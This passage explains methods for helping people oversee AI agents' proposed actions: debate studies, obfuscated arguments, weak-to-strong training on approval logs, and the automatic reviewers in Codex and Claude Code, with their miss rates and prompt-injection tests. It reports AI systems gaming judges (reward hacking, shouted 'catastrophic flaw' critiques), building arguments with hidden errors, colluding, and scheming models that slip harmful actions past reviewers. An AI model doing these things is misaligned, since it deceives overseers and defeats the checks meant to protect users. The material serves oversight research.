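Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information and used weaker models to judge stronger ones. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Both could add rebuttals before the judge, a weaker model from the same family, decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

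Debate beat this one-sided defence for three of the five pairs of models. For these, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false alarm rate barely changed. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics, bringing the total to eight comparisons, and reported an improvement in five. The table gives the judges' scores, which combine how well they recognised right and wrong solutions. A perfect judge scores 1.

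| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
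| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Where debate helped most, nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. One good objection may therefore help an approver almost as much as a full debate with rebuttals, and it takes less time to read.

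The "solution only" scores are a stricter baseline for debate than the one-sided defence scores, and debate clearly beat them in four comparisons rather than five. The exception is the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, which scored 0.746 after a full debate but 0.750 after reading only the solution. Debate seemed to help there because the proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score, as it did in all three mathematics comparisons. An approver may similarly judge a script less well after reading the agent's explanation of why it is safe.

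A commenter on the post objected that the experiment isn't adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accept that description. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about models that compete to win, but letting the critic agree suits approval better than forcing it to object. If 990 of 1,000 proposals are good, a critic that must always object would argue against all 990 good ones.

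### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

Suppose a critic says that the billing backup is turned off. An approver can check the backup settings, or refuse the script because the critic sounds certain. Elasky and colleagues looked for this difference in the judges' written reasoning. They counted a judge as verifying a claim if it worked through the problem itself, for example by running the critic's counterexample by hand, and as taking the claim on trust if it merely summarised what the critic had said.

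In the three pairs that benefited in the original experiment, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of its correct verdicts when a critic was present. On programming problems, having a critic reduced how often the gpt-oss judge did its own checking from 67–82% of the time to 16–31%, and its score didn't improve.

The post describes this as a minimum level of ability, below which a judge summarises arguments instead of testing them. This ability is different from skill at solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself but gained a great deal from debate, while the gpt-oss judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, or it has nothing useful to add. These conditions are plausible explanations, but there were too few pairs of models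 to establish them as rules.

Even the judges that did their own checking mostly agreed with the critic. Elasky and colleagues write in the post that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". On programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop may come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics make more mistakes on hard ones.

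An approver doesn't have to trust the critic if an objection ends in a fact they can check in a minute. At that rate, investigating the 126 warnings in the earlier critic example would take about two hours instead of 25.

### People as judges

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In their five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words.

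People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy was 51.3% before it and 48.8% after. Among models acting as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. An approver couldn't rely on such a debate to protect customer data. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A company might therefore ask more than one person to judge a debate over an irreversible action. The questions were about facts, so the figures may not apply to debates about code or agents' actions.

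*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results with simpler forms of help. In an experiment described in the 2025 preprint, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

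In another experiment, people researched the model's answers online, and one group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Approvers who look things up can likewise feel that they have verified a proposal when they have mainly found support for what they already believed.

Neither experiment was a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But the participants saw the model's own answer, just as an approver knows which side the agent is on. Ideally, a debate's judge wouldn't know which side the model favors. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless proposals from the same agent will probably expect the next one to be harmless too.

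Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from participants answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. An approver who rejects only the proposals they recognise as wrong uses the same strategy, which protects less as agents' mistakes become harder to recognise.

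### Debaters that learn to win

Training with debate has given modest but promising results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the trained model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When an opponent criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap left by training without an opponent.

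The critics also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in an accompanying article, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that critics used bold text and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Without a limit on the length of critiques, accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, but a short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

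A length limit would also suit approvers and save them time. An opponent that has learned to win will probably object strongly even to good proposals. That can be acceptable in training, because the opponent's job is to put pressure on the first model, and the developers use only that model's first answer in deployment. But in a review workflow, the approver reads the exaggerated objection and may act on it.

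Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the best way to use debate on deployed models is to train the models for it first and then sometimes run a full debate. Otherwise, two models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, a 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

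A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim itself with another claim chosen the same way. After many steps, at least one claim is probably false, but the debater doesn't know which. The honest opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the mistake.

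The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because some are correct. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the false one. In the other 95% of cases, every step checked is correct, as it would be if the whole argument were sound.

This weakens the case that a short debate can replace a long computation. In the example with prime numbers, the opponent could always tell which half contained the error, but real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to still hold despite a few.

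Even an honest agent can produce such an argument. It might justify a large data migration with 200 claims about which services use which tables, one of them wrong. An opponent could suspect that the migration will break something without being able to say what.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem in 2025 with different rules. One model, the prover, splits its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each claim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

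*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a false argument without much more computation than the prover uses. However, some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities of its smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion.

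Suppose a migration is safe only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99% likely to be true, the migration is about 82% likely to be safe. At 96% each, that falls to about 44%. The argument is unstable because few people can tell 99% from 96% when judging such claims. The agent could do better with several tests that each cover the whole migration, so that its case doesn't depend on any single test. If it can't find a stable argument, the rules favour rejection. In an approval workflow, this means missing fewer unsafe proposals but rejecting more safe ones.

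The theory is still changing. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a simpler procedure for the same class of problems, with guarantees that hold in the worst case rather than on average. Practice lags behind the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator games and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited a weak estimator or conveyed no useful information. Well-designed debate rules therefore don't help much unless training also leads models to the honest strategy.

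### Agents that decide as they go

"AI safety via debate" (Irving et al., 2018) proposes holding one debate per action for agents that act step by step. Debate might otherwise seem to require a complete plan, which agents often lack because they choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Debating every action is demanding but possible during training, and no debate is needed once the model is in use.

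If an agent takes 200 actions and an approver spends four minutes judging a debate about each one, the approver needs more than 13 hours. Holding the debates after the agent acts would keep it from waiting, but they could then only reveal harm that had already happened. That may be good enough for edits that someone can undo, but not for deleting customer data.

Debating the whole plan in advance has a different weakness. Irving and colleagues point out that debate works badly for predicting processes that involve chance, because a dishonest debater can describe a future in which every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. An agent could similarly defend an unfinished plan by claiming at each step that it will find what the plan needs, and its opponent couldn't identify any one claim as false.

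The objection therefore rules out debating everything an agent does, but not debating particular decisions. When the agent asks to run the deletion script, the script already exists and the live system's settings can be checked. The opponent can also refer to earlier steps, which matters when harmless-looking actions add up to something the user has forbidden. A debate needs a question whose answer depends mostly on facts that already exist, but it doesn't need a complete plan.

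### When a debate is worth the approver's time

A debate of six 100-word statements takes about three minutes to read, and checking one fact might take another minute. An approver with two hours could judge 30 such debates or carefully review 10 proposals at 12 minutes each. If they choose the proposals at random and a careful review catches every fault, the debates catch more faults only if each debate has more than a one-in-three chance of exposing a fault in its proposal. No experiment has measured that chance for agents' proposals.

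A critic's first message gives most of the benefit, so it makes sense to start with that. If the critic raises no objection, or the agent accepts the objection and fixes the fault, there is nothing to debate. If the agent disputes the objection, its reply is useful because it may show the approver that the objection was a false alarm. Further turns are worth reading only if they bring the dispute closer to something the approver can check.

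Even one round of debate is usually too slow for an ordinary permission prompt. Debate is best suited to plans, pull requests and commands that would be hard to reverse, such as the one that deletes the accounts. It does little to settle a preference, such as whether two years is the right cutoff.

Some debates will end with two plausible stories and nothing the approver can check. The approver shouldn't then side with the more convincing model. They can instead refuse the proposal, ask for a version that is easier to verify, or insist on a backup that makes the action reversible.

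## Weak-to-strong training: learning from an approver's imperfect decisions

Decomposition, critique and debate are meant to improve the approver's decisions. Weak-to-strong training instead trains a stronger model on those decisions, mistakes included, and depends on that model making better decisions than the ones it was trained on.

This can work because a large model has learned a lot before anyone trains it to review proposals. If it can write a database script, it can probably identify, at least roughly, which scripts destroy data. The labels only have to train the model to use the relevant part of what it has learned, and labels with some mistakes may be enough for that.

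### How much of the gap a student recovers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human supervisor:

1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
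3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best they would expect from the student.

The result is a fraction called the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 81% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0.

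The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a great deal by task:

| Task | Ordinary training | With the most helpful addition |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to about 0.4 when the models were closer in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on in steps |
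| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Higher by 0.1 to 0.2 |

Adding a confidence loss, which rewards the student for keeping its own confident answers when the labels disagree with them, helped on language tasks. The third task, reward modelling, is probably the closest of the three to approval, since both involve judging whether a piece of work is good. Burns and colleagues leave open why the method did so badly on this task.

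Newer work has recovered more of the gap, but only in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which recovered 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The agents' second-best method made the results on code worse.

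The score of 0.97 is partly due to the set-up, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and saw their score each time. The student model was also small, with 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, the improvement was half a point, which could be chance.

### No help with the proposal on screen

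Weak-to-strong training only changes a model that will handle later proposals, so it doesn't help an employee who has two minutes to review a deletion script now. A critic's comment can help by leading the employee to reject the script.

The method therefore applies to approval only if a company trains a model on approvers' decisions. It could train a reviewer model to predict which proposals should go ahead, or train the agent itself to make proposals that people accept. The reviewer model is closer to the experiments, which mostly involved sorting examples into two classes. Burns and colleagues would also like to use the method to answer the question "Is it safe to execute?" about code. Training the agent on approvers' decisions adds the risk that it learns to please approvers rather than do good work.

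### Training on an approval log

Suppose a log contains 1,000 permission prompts. People should have refused 20 of them, but they refused only 3 of those 20 and approved the rest. A model that always approves matches 997 of the 1,000 recorded decisions, or 99.7%, but catches none of the 20 bad proposals. A perfect reviewer would refuse all 20 and match only 983 decisions. If a company chooses between the two by agreement with its log, it will choose the model that always approves.

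The performance gap recovered would reveal the problem with a model that always approves, if the company measures performance as the share of bad prompts caught. The approvers caught 15%, and the model catches none. If a model trained on correct labels would catch 90%, the model that always approves scores (0 − 15) / (90 − 15) = −0.2. But the company can't calculate this score from the log, because the log doesn't contain the correct answers.

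Burns and colleagues largely avoided the problem by giving their language tasks roughly equal numbers of examples in each class. Their confidence loss relies on this balance, and they report poor results from confidence losses on very unbalanced data. They suggest estimating the right balance for such data from the weak labels. In this log, that method would set the student's target at refusing 0.3% of prompts, when the correct share is 2%.

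A company with a larger log can train on equal numbers of refusals and approvals. In 100,000 prompts with the same proportions, people refuse 300 and approve 99,700, and 1,700 of those approvals are wrong. If the company trains on the 300 refusals and 300 approvals chosen at random, only about 5 of the 600 labels will be wrong, and a model that always approves will agree with just half of them. Whether the trained model catches the 1,700 bad prompts that people approved depends on how much they resemble the 300 that people refused.

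In real logs, people also refuse good proposals as a matter of taste. If most refusals are of this kind, the model mainly learns people's preferences. The company can separate "this is dangerous" from "I'd do it another way" if approvers give a reason when they refuse.

### Which mistakes the student copies

Suppose approvers miss bad prompts at random because their attention lapses. They refuse about 15% of every kind of bad prompt and none of the good ones. A model that learns to estimate the chance of refusal will score bad prompts at about 15% and good ones at about 0%. With the usual cutoff of 50%, it approves everything. With a cutoff of 5%, it could catch nearly all the bad prompts, even though the approvers missed about 85% of them.

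Now suppose the approvers always refuse a command that deletes the whole project folder, but always approve scripts that treat customers who never log in as inactive. The model learns a score of 0% for those scripts, the same as for good prompts, so no cutoff separates them. More data of the same kind only makes the model more confident that the scripts are fine. Its existing information about destroying data might still affect how it scores the scripts, but training on these labels works against that.

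Burns and colleagues found the same difference in experiments. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, but it gained little when it could easily predict the supervisor's mistakes. In an extreme version of the second case, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into each question, and the average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Even with the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

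An approval log can contain similar hints. If it records who the approver was and how many prompts they had already answered, a model can learn who clicks "yes" to everything instead of which commands are dangerous. The company can hide this information from the model. It can also use it to estimate how far to trust each label, so that a "yes" after 50 prompts counts for less. In a roughly similar way, one method that the AI agents found estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of example, corrects the labels accordingly and retrains the student. It recovered 0.78 of the gap on chat preferences but gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

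Training for longer can make a student copy more of its supervisor's mistakes. In the reward modelling task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned these mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training too long.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing, so they may be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small model's.

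Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the distinction between copied and outgrown mistakes into a formula. For one simple type of learner, the supervisor's average squared error has two parts, one that the student can reproduce and one that it can't:

supervisor's error = reproducible part + other part

student's error = reproducible part + error the student would make with correct labels

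The student beats its supervisor only if the "other part" is larger than the error it would make with correct labels. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisor's average error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Large language models are more complicated than these learners, but the result is a good reason not to judge an approval log by its error rate alone. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled examples can't always reveal whether training helped, however many there are. A modest number of correct labels can reveal this, and there are several ways to get them.

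### Fewer labels, made with more care

Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a labelling budget between quick labels and careful ones. In one set of experiments, a careful label cost ten times as much as a quick one, and the student trained on the quick labels before the careful ones:

| Budget, in units of one careful label | Share of quick labels in the best mix | Student's accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
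| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only quick labels worked best on a small budget, a mixture of quick and careful labels on a medium one, and only careful labels on a large one. Larger models needed fewer careful labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general knowledge test after training on ten examples, though its earlier training data may have included similar questions.

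An approval log already contains the quick labels, so collecting them takes no extra work. Carefully reviewing 250 prompts at 12 minutes each would take 50 hours. If 2% of prompts are bad, a random sample of that size would include only about 5 bad ones, too few to learn much from. The company could instead review prompts that a critic has flagged and add some with planted faults. It would still need a random sample to find out what the critic misses.

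Mallen and Belrose also tried using the careful labels on the examples the partly trained student was least confident about. With a budget of 257, accuracy was 79% instead of 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. This method also can't be relied on to find systematic mistakes, because a student that has learned to accept the deletion script may do so with high confidence.

### Training on easy cases

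People can judge a ten-line script much more reliably than a 400-line one. A company could therefore train a reviewer only on proposals that people can check properly and hope that it also judges harder ones well. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

The evidence on whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) cites two encouraging studies from 2024. In one, models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In the other, training on easy tasks worked better for models that evaluate answers than for models that write them, so the approach may suit a model that reviews proposals.

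Their own results are less encouraging. They sorted the questions in six tests into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of models had done on them, then trained models on one level and tested them on the rest. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on, and sometimes did worse on distant levels than before training. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in chess, where students trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones but not on the hardest.

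These results may be too pessimistic for approval. Kordi and colleagues trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, and each level of the smallest test contained only about 75 questions. But they also found that what people consider hard has little to do with what is hard for models. A short script may therefore be hard for the reviewer model even if it is easy for the approver.

The company should therefore test the reviewer on hard proposals before trusting it with them. It might have experts spend a day on each of 50 long scripts, then check whether the reviewer agrees with the experts. The company can do this when approvers miss faults for lack of time. If nobody understands the faults, it can't produce correct labels. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers would then have to predict how well the training generalises instead of measuring it.

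### Labels corrected by outcomes

Sometimes the correct label becomes known later. For example, once the company discovers that the deletion script destroyed invoices, it can change the script's label from "approve" to "refuse". Relabeling can correct systematic mistakes, because the damage happens whether or not any approver knew what to look for.

Suppose 5 of the 17 wrongly approved prompts in the log of 1,000 cause damage that someone notices within three months. Correcting their labels raises the number of bad prompts labelled "refuse" from 3 to 8. The other 12 keep the wrong label, and their damage is likely to be slow or hard to see, as with a leaked password that nobody has used yet.

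Outcomes also correct only mistaken approvals. A refused action never runs, so the company doesn't learn whether it would have been harmless. To find mistaken refusals, the company could run some of the refused commands on a copy of the system.

Testing proposals in this way is generally a good source of labels. Some of the AI agents in the weak-to-strong experiment wrote and ran tests on the programs they were supposed to judge, which gave them the right answers without the weak labels. The researchers disqualified these entries because they defeated the purpose of the experiment, but a company that wants a good reviewer has no reason to forbid such tests.

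Training the agent on corrected labels is riskier than training a reviewer model on them if the reviewer doesn't choose actions. The agent can learn to make outcomes look good, which the training method MONA is meant to prevent. The reviewer has less opportunity to do this, but the problem returns if its verdicts are used to reward the agent.

### Does this count as oversight?

Burns and colleagues describe their method as a complement to scalable oversight. They use "scalable oversight" to mean improving people's supervision, while weak-to-strong training is meant to get good behaviour from a model despite poor supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes the same distinction, and Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as separate ways to train agents on work that people are bad at judging.

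Researchers define scalable oversight differently. Mallen and Belrose use the 2016 definition, which concerns cost, and argue that it includes any method that gets more out of limited feedback. Anthropic uses the term for the whole problem of aligning models that are smarter than people, and calls weak-to-strong supervision a proxy for that problem.

Much of this disagreement is about words, but it matters to a company that describes its approvals as overseen. Under the broader definition, the company could train a reviewer on its approval log and say it uses scalable oversight, even though its approvers judge proposals no better than before. The narrower definition makes it clearer who has improved.

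The two approaches also work well together. Approvers who use a critic or read a debate should make fewer systematic mistakes, which would make their decisions better labels for training a reviewer model. If that model then points out faults to the approver, it acts as a critic, and its help counts as oversight under either definition.

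## Automatic approval: a model that decides in the person's place

An automatic approver makes the decision itself, whereas a critic only advises the person who decides. If the automatic approver accepts a proposal, the agent carries on and nobody sees a prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic both released automatic approvers for their coding agents in spring 2026 and have published enough detail to follow a request through each system.

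### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review handles its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI, these include requests to run commands that need wider permissions, make blocked network requests, edit files outside the permitted folders and visit new websites. Actions the sandbox already allows go ahead without review.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent that only decides whether the action should run. It sees the proposed action and a shortened record of the session, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands with their outputs. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. It can use read-only actions to look up missing information, but it rarely does. It may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it.

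If the reviewer refuses, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must either find a safer way to continue or stop and ask the user. After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again.

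*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3.

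The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, so Trębacz and colleagues estimated the miss rate by testing the reviewer on synthetic cases. It refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt injection. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. On a benchmark of whole sessions, it refused at least one action in 96.1% of them.

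The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users at OpenAI had approved, so its false alarm rate was about 0.9% if all of those requests were good. But people and models that tried to mislead the reviewer sometimes succeeded, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox. Anthropic describes a fixed order of checks for each action:

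1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or force a permission prompt. It suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as every command beginning with `python`.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only "block" or "allow", and errs towards blocking. If it blocks, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic measured the results at launch:

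| | Good actions blocked, in 10,000 from real use | Bad actions allowed, in 52 from real use | Bad actions allowed, in 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more bad actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

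The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. Unlike the Codex reviewer, it doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the outputs of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse at catching agents that overstepped. But without the outputs, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a search result or made it up.

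After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user can also open a list of refused actions and allow the agent to retry one. If the classifier refuses 3 actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and it returns to auto mode once they approve the action. If the classifier gives no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026, and later extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on nearly all accounts. The classifier first ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the error rates in the table may be out of date.

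### Harm in real sessions

In a test environment, auto mode was much better than the 1,053 testers at stopping plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

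Serious harm, meaning a severity of 7 or above, includes deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference held at every severity level.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose 10 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. People also chose whether to use auto mode at the time, so they may have used it for different work. The grading model could have made mistakes, though these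 would bias the comparison only if they were more common in one mode.

Outside companies tested how well the systems resist deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against auto mode. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond those it had prepared for.

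Trajectory Labs, another testing company, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The evaluation doesn't show that auto mode has the better reviewer, because the two products' models differed greatly in how well they resisted attacks on their own. With no reviewer, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review cut the success rate by about 69%, while auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

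### Who evaluates the reviewer?

Automatic approval removes most prompts, but people still have to decide what the reviewing model should allow, deal with its refusals and find out what it gets wrong.

In auto mode, an organisation writes its policy in ordinary sentences. Anthropic advises organisations to list the code repositories, storage and internal services they trust, and the places that hold sensitive data. They can also add rules that always apply, rules that a user's explicit request can override, and exceptions. One badly written sentence can affect thousands of actions, so approving a policy can matter far more than answering one permission prompt.

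Claude Code can also draft policy entries based on the project and recent commands. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. The draft is itself a proposal that needs approval, and someone who used to click through permission prompts may accept it without reading it.

Checking the reviewer's decisions is also difficult, because its misses are hidden among the approvals. Suppose 1 in 1,000 approved actions is bad. Someone who checks 50 approvals at random has about a 5% chance of finding a bad action. To have a 95% chance, they would need to check about 3,000, which would take 600 hours at 12 minutes each.

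A company can instead test the reviewer on actions it knows are bad, but such a test covers only the kinds of fault that someone has recognised. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the test left out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The sample is also small, so the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

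People therefore still have to oversee the automatic reviewer, but this can be easier than judging the agent's proposals. A company can test the reviewer before using it, with no agent waiting, and experts can spend a day on each test case if they need to. The company can repeat the test whenever the reviewer changes. A model also doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment auto mode blocked dangerous commands as often late in a session as early on.

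This makes automatic approval a good remedy for inattention. It also helps with lack of time if the reviewing model investigates more than a hurried person would. But people can't test whether the model catches a fault that none of them understands well enough to recognise.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", in which a model deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. The researchers recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic points out that its classifier can still stop a model that conceals its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule.

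### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

Like a critic, a reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, since in both products the two models usually come from the same company. Suppose an agent submits 10 bad proposals and the reviewer misses 10% of bad proposals in tests. If its misses are independent of the agent's mistakes, one bad proposal gets through on average. But if 4 of the 10 come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it approves all 4 and misses 10% of the other 6, so 4.6 get through on average. The companies' published test results don't separate shared errors from other misses.

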